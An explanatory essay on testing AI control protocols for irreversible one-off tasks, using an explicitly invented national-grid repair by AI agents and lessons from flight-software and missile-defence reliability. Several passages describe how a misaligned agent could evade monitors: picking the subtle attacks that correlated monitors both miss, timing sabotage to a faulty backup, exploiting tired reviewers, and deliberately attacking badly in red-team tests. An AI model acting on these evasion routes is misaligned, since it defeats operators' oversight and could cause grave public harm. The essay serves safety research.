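# Validating AI control protocols for decisive tasks that cannot be rehearsed

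## Decisive tasks, control protocols and the tests behind them

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work out of an AI system that might be working against its operators. The operators surround the system with safeguards such as monitoring, limited permissions and human review. Together, these safeguards are called a control protocol, and they are meant to prevent disaster even if the AI tries to cause one. Researchers test how well a protocol works by running a control evaluation. A red team (people or AI systems assigned to attack something to find its weaknesses) plays an AI that has turned on its operators, and the researchers count how often the safeguards fail.

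When an AI does everyday work, such as writing code inside a company, testers can draw sample tasks from the same pool as the real ones. If something slips past the safeguards, the company can usually repair the damage and fix the protocol. Some proposed uses of AI, however, would happen only once, in the real world, and could not be rehearsed or undone. A control evaluation for such a use has to run on substitute tasks, which raises the question of how far its failure rate can be relied on. Engineers who work on flight software, missile defence and nuclear warheads have faced versions of that question for decades.

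### Decisive tasks, and one invented grid

A decisive task is done only once, and its success or failure has large, lasting consequences that nobody can reverse. A bank's overnight payment run has large consequences, but it is not decisive because the bank repeats it every night and learns from each run. Demolishing a particular building is not decisive either. It happens only once, but a botched job damages only the surrounding area.

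Writers on AI alignment use a narrower term, "pivotal act", for a single action that would settle humanity's long-term prospects for the better or drastically improve them. It would be the most extreme kind of decisive task. Some writers would prefer that nobody attempt one, and *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues instead for many smaller acts by many people and institutions.

People might give a decisive task to an AI without knowing that its goals are good, mostly because a better candidate may not exist in time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that researchers lack even a theoretical approach for determining whether a system is truly aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend. They point out that a test that tempts a model to misbehave can expose a bad one, but a model that passes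 may simply have recognised the test. An operator who insists on proof of good intentions could therefore wait so long that the deadlines for some tasks pass.

AI control is an interim measure meant to prevent disaster even if a model has bad intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats control as a second line of defence that developers should build to limit the damage from a misaligned model, since training will not prevent all misalignment.

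Here is a case to work with. Engineers discover a flaw in the control software of a national power grid, and they have good reason to expect it to bring the network down in ten days. The software runs in thousands of substations, in many versions, and there are too few engineers to repair it by hand. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long jobs on their own with software tools, could do it in time. They would have to work on live systems, because the country cannot switch its grid off for a week and has no second grid to practise on. If the repair succeeds, the lights stay on. If an agent uses its access to do damage instead, the result is a long national blackout, with deaths that no later patch undoes. The operator does not know whether the agents share its goals. (The grid is invented, and so are all the numbers that go with it below.)

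Few AI deployments would be riskier than this one. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control of an AI: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is permitted to do. Energy grids are among its examples of critical systems. The grid operator can reduce the risk by cutting the agent's access and permissions, but only so far, because the agent must be able to change the software to repair it.

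### What goes into a control protocol

A protocol for the grid might give each agent access to one substation's software at a time and revoke it when that repair ends. A log would record every command. A small, cheap AI model would read everything the agents do and pass anything odd to a larger model, which would pass whatever it could not clear to human engineers. Two engineers would have to approve any change that could cut power to a whole region before it was made. Before any patch went live, the agents would write and test it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a test from affecting the outside world.

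Most of these elements appear in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which starts by treating the model like an untrusted insider. An AI system is slightly easier to guard against than a human insider, because it will probably do a more specialised job than an employee, so an operator can restrict its permissions more precisely.

No single layer has to be perfect, because another layer may catch what it misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. It works to the extent that the layers fail independently, and each has known limits. Bengio and colleagues note that human oversight suffers from automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny) and that human decisions are slow. Suppose the repair takes 20,000 changes, and ten engineers review them for twelve hours a day over all ten days. Each change gets less than four minutes of one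 engineer's time. Sandboxing contains harm by keeping the agent from acting on the world, but the patch must eventually leave the sandbox to repair the grid.

### How the red team produces a number

Control evaluations grew out of a change in what developers could claim about safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article for general readers, describes the older argument that a model was safe to release because it could not do anything dangerous. That argument stops working as models improve. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told Transformer that the claim then becomes the weaker one that the AI cannot do dangerous things while people watch it very closely.

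In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops control evaluations, compared them to bank security. A bank expects that some of its tellers are dishonest and arranges its procedures so that they cannot easily steal. In an evaluation, human red-teamers, often with help from AI, play the criminals and propose strategies, and the testers see whether the AI can carry them out.

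For the grid, the testers cannot stage the real task, so they would begin with proxy tasks, such as repairing flaws they had planted in a simulated network of a few substations. The red team learns how the protocol works, then directs a model to do the repair while slipping in a specified harm, such as a fault that would later cut the power. The safeguards operate as they would in the real task, and the testers score each run by whether the harm got past them.

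Suppose it got through in 6 runs out of 200, a measured failure rate of 3%. A somewhat worse protocol could have produced a rate that low by chance, so a careful tester also reports an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound here is just under 6%. Even a test with no failures has an upper bound above zero. The operator would then put the upper bound into a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

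### The bound, and the case for it

In symbols, the argument is short:

$$P(\text{disaster}) \le P(\text{attempt}) \times q, \qquad q = P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

"Disaster" here means one the AI causes on purpose. A mistake by a well-meaning agent could black out the country just as completely, and it needs a separate estimate. The sign is "at most" because an attempt that gets past the safeguards can still fail.

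The attraction is that the operator does not need to estimate the chance of an attempt, which nobody has a good way to measure, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a cautious operator can set this one to 1, which gives $P(\text{disaster}) \le q$. If q is 3%, the chance of deliberate disaster is at most 3%, even if the AI is certain to attack. Any real evidence of the AI's good character lowers that bound.

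When evaluators test how a model behaves of its own accord, a good result is meaningful only if the model behaves the same way in deployment. Evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) undermines that assumption. In a control evaluation, by contrast, the red team supplies the bad behaviour, so a model cannot improve the result by feigning good behaviour.

Testers can also make the test harder than reality by giving the red team a full description of the safeguards and letting it try hundreds of times, learning from each failure. An agent on the real grid would probably know less about the protocol, and one clumsy attempt might get it taken out of service. Safeguards that hold against the red team should therefore hold against a less-informed agent. This is the strongest argument for the method, and it is a very good one for ordinary deployments.

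*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a failed attack should shift an evaluator's beliefs. The shift depends on how much more likely the attack is to fail against a sound system than against an unsound one. Kaur writes about testing models for harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to control protocols. Suppose a red-team campaign would break a weak protocol 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the protocol is sound increase ninefold. A fixed list of test prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence, if the harm it tests for occurs once in a thousand prompts under the worse hypothesis and half as often under the better one.

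The same calculation limits how much "harder than reality" a test can usefully be. If the campaign would break the weak protocol 90% of the time and the sound one 85%, then five campaigns in a row that fail to break the protocol provide less evidence than one did before. A test that nearly every protocol fails does little to distinguish good protocols from bad. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and anyone using a real red team would have to measure its rates.

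### Two values of q

So far, q has meant the value the testers measured, $q_{\text{test}}$. The operator needs $q_{\text{real}}$, the chance that the safeguards fail on the actual grid during the actual ten days. Making the test harsh supports the argument that $q_{\text{real}}$ is no larger than $q_{\text{test}}$, but the measurement alone does not establish this. Kaur points out that harm rates in general are not properties of a model, because they change with the procedure for provoking the harm, the scoring rule or the threat model even when the model stays the same.

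Experimental scientists call this the problem of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats a standard definition of external validity as whether a causal relationship holds when persons, settings, treatments and outcomes change. The comparable factors in a control evaluation are the task, surroundings, attacker and safeguards. The gap between test and deployment includes any difference in these factors that could make the real failure rate differ from the measured one.

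The *task* differs because the testers planted the flaws in their simulated substations and know what a correct repair looks like, whereas the real flaw is in old code that nobody fully understands. A reviewer of the real repair may be unable to tell a malicious change from a necessary one that looks strange.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how far AI helps people do harm, proposes a way to check whether proxy tasks resemble the real one. Researchers place tasks in a common space according to their similarity, then confirm that performance on a proxy predicts performance on other tasks within a set distance. Only then do they extend the finding to the more distant, dangerous task. The paper's example of a passing mark is an out-of-sample $R^2$ above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the results. A proxy could therefore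 pass while leaving almost three quarters unexplained, and extending the finding to the task nobody can run would still rest on judgement.

The *surroundings* of the test are a small simulated network with steady demand that nobody else is adjusting. On the live grid, the weather changes, a neighbouring country alters its imports, and control-room staff make adjustments. An unusual voltage reading that would stand out in the simulator has many possible innocent causes there. A monitor that raised an alarm at every such reading would halt the repair, while one tuned to ignore them would miss more sabotage.

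The claim that the test is harder than reality is most difficult to defend for the *attacker*. The red team on the simulated grid can try only the attacks its members think of. The real agents may know more about industrial software than any team of people, and could notice a weakness that the red team never considered. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI's capabilities but never upper bounds, because nobody can tell whether the testers have found everything the model can do. They cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

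They also point out that evaluators assessing misuse need only outdo the human attackers they worry about, whereas evaluators assessing a misaligned system acting on its own would have to match whatever that system can do. If the red team uses the model itself to attack, the model might also deliberately attack badly. So the red team can have every advantage in information and still be a weaker attacker than the model, in which case $q_{\text{test}}$ is too low.

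Finally, the *safeguards* themselves may differ between the test and the real repair. During the test, rested engineers review changes knowing that some runs contain an attack. By day eight of the real repair, the same engineers have approved some 15,000 harmless changes, they are behind schedule, and a manager has widened the agents' permissions to save time. The protocol in operation is no longer the written one that the red team attacked. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that organisations may cut back on safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, when those safeguards cost money or take time.

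A little arithmetic shows how much one such difference can matter. Suppose that in the test the AI monitors missed 10% of attacks and the engineers missed 30% of those that reached them. Then

$$q_{\text{test}} = 0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\%.$$

If fatigue doubles the engineers' miss rate to 60%, $q_{\text{real}}$ is 6%. If no engineer could recognise the attack, it is 10%. Running the original test 20,000 times instead of 200 would estimate the 3% more precisely but provide no information about the other two figures. The test can also overestimate $q_{\text{real}}$, because a real agent that knows little about the monitors might succeed far less often than the red team did.

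### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They trace it to several causes. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Models can also score well but behave badly in use. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a system might fail.

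They also caution that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. Results vary with the team's members, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. The report notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Transformer had described tests of countermeasures as rudimentary and without common standards. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, still describe AI control as "nascent".

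These problems do not all apply equally to control evaluations. The warm chatbot example concerns how models behave on their own, which a control evaluation does not depend on. But the problem of unforeseen failures applies fully, because a red team can only try attacks it thinks of.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them rated each study separately, and a majority vote settled disagreements. None of the 19 reached high external validity. This result doesn't directly show how valid today's control evaluations are, because the studies tested for dangerous traits rather than whether safeguards hold, and used models from mid-2025 or earlier. But the explanation Uuk and colleagues offer also applies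 to control evaluations. They suggest that high external validity may be out of reach for responsible research on the most dangerous properties, because a sufficiently realistic test would itself be dangerous. The grid operator has the same problem, since the only fully realistic test of the protocol is the repair.

The outcome of the repair will not settle whether the protocol was good, either. Researchers could discover the fault in the warm chatbots because they had many answers to compare with the benchmark scores, whereas the grid operator gets only one outcome. Suppose the agents did attempt sabotage and the lights stayed on. That result had at least a 99% chance if $q_{\text{real}}$ was 1%, and at least an 80% chance if it was 20%, so a single success does little to help the operator distinguish a good protocol from a lucky one.

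## What failure-free tests of flight software can prove

The outcome of the repair will not show whether the protocol was sound, so the grid operator's evidence has to come from tests beforehand. Suppose the red team attacks 300 times in those tests and never gets through. Aviation engineers had to work out what they could conclude from a record like that when computers began to fly aircraft. Civil flight-control software is required to fail less than once in a billion flight hours.

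Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check such a figure by testing. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their example is slightly stricter than the requirement: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. Testers can run several copies of the software at once, so the expected length of the test is

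$$D = \mu \, \frac{r}{n},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean time to failure, $r$ the number of failures the testers wait for and $n$ the number of copies. With one copy and one failure, the test lasts about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it lasts 114 years. One failure is thin evidence, though. To keep the risks of rejecting good software and of accepting software ten times worse down to a few per cent, the testers have to wait for three failures, which takes the 10,000 copies 342 years. Test budgets for such systems rarely stretch to more than ten copies.

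Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them, so they might try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) explains why progress slows so much. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one IBM dataset he cites, about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

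The grid operator's problem looks much easier. If the network will otherwise almost certainly collapse within ten days, even a 1% chance of successful sabotage may be acceptable. Simulating an attack also takes only hours. Butler and Finelli also found that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. In their example, the system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, which shortens the million years of testing to 1.3 years.

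### The bound for zero failures

Let $p$ be the chance that any one attack gets past the safeguards, and suppose that it is the same for every attack and that the attacks are independent. The chance that all $n$ attacks fail is then $(1-p)^n$. To get the 95% upper bound, find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

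For 300 attacks the bound is 1%. A single success by the red team would have raised it to about 1.6%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so the operator would need 3,000 attacks without a failure to claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

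The 95% describes the method's reliability. If $p$ were 1% or higher, a failure-free run of 300 would occur at most about one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before the test.

The bound is also a poor best estimate of $p$. An operator who initially thought every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible would now put the chance that the next attack succeeds at 1 in 302, or 0.33%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds can backfire in later decisions, and recommends being candid about uncertainty rather than conservative. If a slower repair plan had 30 clean rehearsals and the AI plan had 300, their bounds would be about 10% and 1%. An operator who compared the bounds would choose the AI plan, even though neither plan had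 failed and the bounds differed only because the AI plan had been tested more.

### A clean record and a longer future

Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 how much a spell without failures says about the time to come. Their answer, as Littlewood reports it, is that a system which has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours. The result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with the evidence. Suppose the system fails at an unknown constant rate $\lambda$, and that before the test every value of $\lambda$ seemed equally plausible. Then

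$$P(\text{survives } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a failure-free test, the software has a 50% chance of surviving a further period as long as the test, and a 10% chance of surviving one nine times as long. To be 99% sure that it will survive a given period, testers need a failure-free test 99 times as long as that period. An operator with a more optimistic prior would get better odds, but the extra confidence would come from the prior, not from the test.

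This problem also applies to a decisive task, because a task that happens only once can still contain many attempts. With the corresponding flat prior for separate trials, the chance that the protocol stops all of the next $m$ attacks after stopping all of the first $n$ is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After stopping 300 attacks, the protocol has a 99.7% chance of stopping the next one. If agents at a hundred substations each made one attempt, the chance of stopping them all would be only 75%. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as one trial. If it is a single attack, the chance of stopping every attack depends heavily on how many could occur in the ten days. If it is a whole ten-day repair, during which the AI can attack as often as it chooses, 300 trials require far more testing.

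### Why redundant safeguards do not multiply

Adding layers may be less of a shortcut to a low failure rate than it seems. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. Software engineers had the same idea of adding layers in the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority output wins. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that the vote goes wrong in an hour is about $10^{-8}$. If they are not, it could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$.

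In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

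Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet as many as eight programs failed together on some cases. If the programs had failed independently at their average rate of 0.07%, the chance of seeing one such case in a million cases would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers were students working on one problem, and there was some dispute about the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the conclusion.

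One explanation is that people make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly alike. Littlewood describes a subtler cause, which would remain even if the versions had nothing to do with each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other version becomes more likely to fail as well. If $\theta$ is the chance that a version fails on a given input, and two versions are equally good and independent on every single input, then

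$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the answer that simple multiplication gives. The second grows with the differences in difficulty.

Two monitors on the grid might each miss 2% of crude attacks and 82% of subtle ones. If nine attacks in ten are crude and the rest are subtle, each monitor misses 10% of attacks overall, as before. Both miss $0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2$, or 6.8%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. This assumes that the attacks arrive in those proportions. An agent that recognised which attacks were subtle would use only those, and would get past both monitors 67% of the time.

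The earlier 3% estimate for the grid protocol avoided this mistake because the engineers' 30% miss rate was measured on attacks that had already got past the monitors. If the testers had measured the engineers on a fresh sample of ordinary attacks, multiplying the miss rates would have been wrong.

Language models would do much of the monitoring, and there is now considerable evidence that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. So a better pair of monitors may miss fewer attacks, but a larger share of the attacks that one misses may also be missed by the other.

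Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. This conflicts with the 2025 finding about developers, perhaps because the earlier work used multiple-choice questions and the later one used judgements of which answer people prefer. Even a different type of system can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, specialised type of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident mistakes. All four papers are about grading and answering questions, so they don't show how often two monitors would miss the same sabotage, but they do make it a bad default to assume that monitors' errors are independent. Shared errors matter outside monitoring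 too, because, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have cut the cost of producing extra versions of a program and people are experimenting with them again.

Redundancy still helps. Littlewood says the experiments agree that several versions do better than one, but that it is hard to know by how much. The safe way to measure this is to attack both monitors at once and count the attacks that both miss. To claim a joint miss rate below 1%, testers then need 300 attacks without a joint miss, the same number as for any other system. They can't shorten this by testing each monitor briefly and multiplying the miss rates, because that assumes the monitors fail independently, and a short joint test can't establish independence. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence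 predicts. Someone who tested them for a hundred years would most likely never see a joint failure.

### What the 300 attacks would have to be

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the conditions for basing a reliability claim on a program's past record. Each trial must be independent of the ones before it, the chance of failure must stay constant, and testers must detect every failure. The inputs in future use must also follow exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the record.

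They explain the strictness with the example of a program that has a maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the program then stops doing its critical job. The supplier's record doesn't show this because nobody uses maintenance mode in normal operation. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will occasionally fail, however long its failure-free record. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

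A red-team test on the simulated grid does well on one of the four conditions, because the red team planted the harm and knows whether it got through. Constancy is doubtful, partly because reviewers tire. Independence and the distribution of inputs are more serious problems.

A good red-teamer learns from each failed attack and adapts the next. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes in this way has run one trial. The trial is the campaign, and an independent repetition means starting again with a different operator and nothing carried over. If ten red-teamers made 30 attacks each, then $n$ is 10, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Attacks from a fixed list are less entangled, but many of them will be variations on a theme. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

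$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of attacks in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Twelve families of 25 attacks with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 300 attacks are then worth about 88 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

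The distribution is harder to repair, because there is no population of real attacks to sample from. Flight engineers can record the gusts and sensor readings that aircraft meet and build their tests from those. An agent that wanted to cause a blackout would choose its moment and method, and would look for the conditions that the tests had left out. Kaur makes the general argument that if a system fails only in situations that hardly ever occur in testing but nearly always occur in use, it will pass almost any number of tests and then fail. So a clean record places no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless somebody adds an assumption that links test conditions to those in use.

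The claim that the test is harder than reality is such an assumption. If it is true, the bound also holds in reality even though the distributions differ, but the 300 attacks provide no evidence about whether it is true. Statisticians can also reweight test results to match a new setting, but only if the tests include the situations that matter in that setting.

### How far current tests fall short

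In a July 2026 paper, Kaur turns these problems into three conditions that any safety evaluation must meet. The sample must be large enough to separate a real effect from chance (statistical sufficiency). The test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment (distributional validity). A system that passes must be safe beyond the test items, not just have learned to pass those items (structural generalisation).

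On the first condition, Kaur calculated the power of eight public sets of safety-test prompts, meaning the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. The difference was a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest set, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, with 2,100. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, had 22.6% power, so a developer who had achieved this reduction would usually fail to show it with AdvBench. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models being compared.

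Bounding one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, in line with the rule of three, and seven of the eight sets have that many. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the sets has, and a model with that rate would produce no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time. A rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 prompts, three times what Kaur regards as feasible. Kaur concludes that current sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

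These percentages depend on assumed harm rates, and the eight sets don't all measure the same thing. The smallest tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions. But the contrast between common and rare harms follows from the arithmetic alone.

For the second condition, Kaur compared the wording of two of the sets with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. Prompts within a set resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so the sets do not represent ordinary use. The comparison is little help in judging how well they represent real attacks, because the real queries were ordinary traffic, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead. On the third condition, Kaur cites published attacks that get around a model's safeguards by rewording a request it would normally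 refuse, so passing a fixed list may show only that the model handles that list.

Kaur also found gaps in what AI developers report. Nine of their public documents contained only one result for which readers could learn both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials, and none of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur also asks for a positive control, a test of the red team on a system known to be unsafe, because a failed attack means little if the red team would have failed against any system. For the grid, testers could disable one safeguard without telling the red team and see whether it gets through. If it doesn't, its 300 failures against the full protocol are little evidence that the protocol is safe.

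### What a probability means for one repair

Flight software runs on so many flights that the fraction on which it fails eventually approximates its probability of failure. The grid repair will happen only once, so it will produce no such frequency, and a reader can reasonably ask what a "1%" chance that the safeguards fail would mean.

Software engineers faced part of this question early on because a program has no randomness in it. If it fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time. Littlewood answers that the uncertainty lies in the program's surroundings, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive. The same is true of the protocol. Some combinations of weather, staffing and agent behaviour would defeat it, and nobody knows whether the ten days will bring one of them.

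Past flights show how often an aircraft encounters each kind of input, but for the grid somebody has to judge how likely the combinations are, so the result is a degree of belief. Someone who believes that $q$ is 1% is willing to act as if the outcome depended on drawing the one black ball from an urn of a hundred. The clean attacks support this belief to the extent that the linking assumption is true, and the belief must also allow for the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken.

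A degree of belief is enough to make a decision. In Kaur's version of the standard rule, an evaluator should deploy a system when the odds that it is unsafe are no greater than $1/L$, where $L$ is the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. A regulator who sets $L$ at 100 and starts from even odds needs evidence that lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials without a failure if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and a safe one fails half as often. For most products, a delay does little harm, so $L$ is large. On the grid, delay means a blackout, which may be nearly as bad as sabotage, so $L$ could be close to 1. The deadline reduces how much evidence it is rational to demand, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

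### The case for modest claims

Butler and Finelli considered two options for flight software and found both unsatisfactory. Engineers could relax the reliability requirement to a level that tests can verify, or they could stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. The first option is adequate for many other systems. Littlewood holds that testing can support modest reliability claims. For example, 4,600 failure-free demands support a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence, if the demands are representative of real use.

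His main example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts reviewed evidence from the development process, code analysis and extensive testing, although the tests were not statistically representative of real demands. They agreed that the evidence supported a rate of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000. The station's engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was good enough, because the plant also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup.

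Littlewood shows that a backup like this can justify a form of multiplication after all. Suppose the backup is so simple that engineers can hope to prove it free of design faults, and they put the chance that it has one at 1%. Assume pessimistically that a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{main fails}) \times P(\text{backup is faulty}).$$

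If the main system's probability of failure is one in 10,000, the result is one in a million, which is too low for any feasible test to show directly. The formula requires that whether the backup has a fault be independent of the main system's failures. This is more believable than the independence N-version programming requires, where two complicated programs must fail on different inputs.

The grid operator could install something similar, such as a hard-wired limit on how much of the network can lose power at once, which no software command can change. If the main protocol fails 3% of the time, the limit has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the two are independent, the chance of both failing is 0.03%. A hostile agent could break that independence by attacking only when it had found a fault in the limit. A national blackout would still require the limit to be faulty, so the operator could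 claim a risk of at most 1%, provided that the 1% estimate was sound.

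## Missile-defence software, Mars probes and the dispute over first tries

Flight engineers can use past flights to predict roughly what future ones will meet. Engineers working on missile defence in the 1980s had no such record, because their software would face an enemy who wanted it to fail. In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software that could detect a Soviet attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at them. Its first real use would be in a nuclear war, and would probably be its only one.

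### Parnas's case against the software

SDI's managers convened a panel on the computing problem. Parnas, one of its members, resigned on 28 June 1985 and published his reasons. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argued that nobody would ever be able to trust the software that SDI required. Parnas did not object to defence work in general and had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years.

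His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A beam that holds under ten tonnes and under twenty will also hold under fifteen, because a small change in the load makes a small change in the strain. In a program, changing one input can trigger a path that no one has tested, so a successful test is weak evidence about similar cases, and a large program has far too many states to test them all. Programmers make software reliable by running it in realistic conditions and fixing what breaks.

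The designers of a missile defence system would have to guess what they were defending against. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about its targets to recognise them, decide how often to take readings and filter out noise. The Soviet Union could change some of its missiles' characteristics on the day of battle, and Parnas expected this to cause subtle but fatal errors.

The attack would also disable some of the defence's own sensors, weapons and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Parnas had seen software cope with failed components only under four conditions, none of which missile defence met: engineers knew from experience which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

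No test could reproduce such a battle. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flight tests in near-battle conditions, and some bugs still appear only in battle. Armed forces normally fix those bugs on the spot. Parnas describes programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs. The software would also have to meet strict deadlines under a workload that nobody could forecast. It would be the largest software project anyone had attempted, and different teams would keep changing its parts.

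Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". On this view, the software might have worked, but its owners would have had no good reason to think so until a war had started.

### Testing the parts

The rest of the panel replied in December with the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They agreed with Parnas that such a large program would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole system except in a war. But they thought engineers could develop the technology within several years, as long as designers made the system easy to test from the start.

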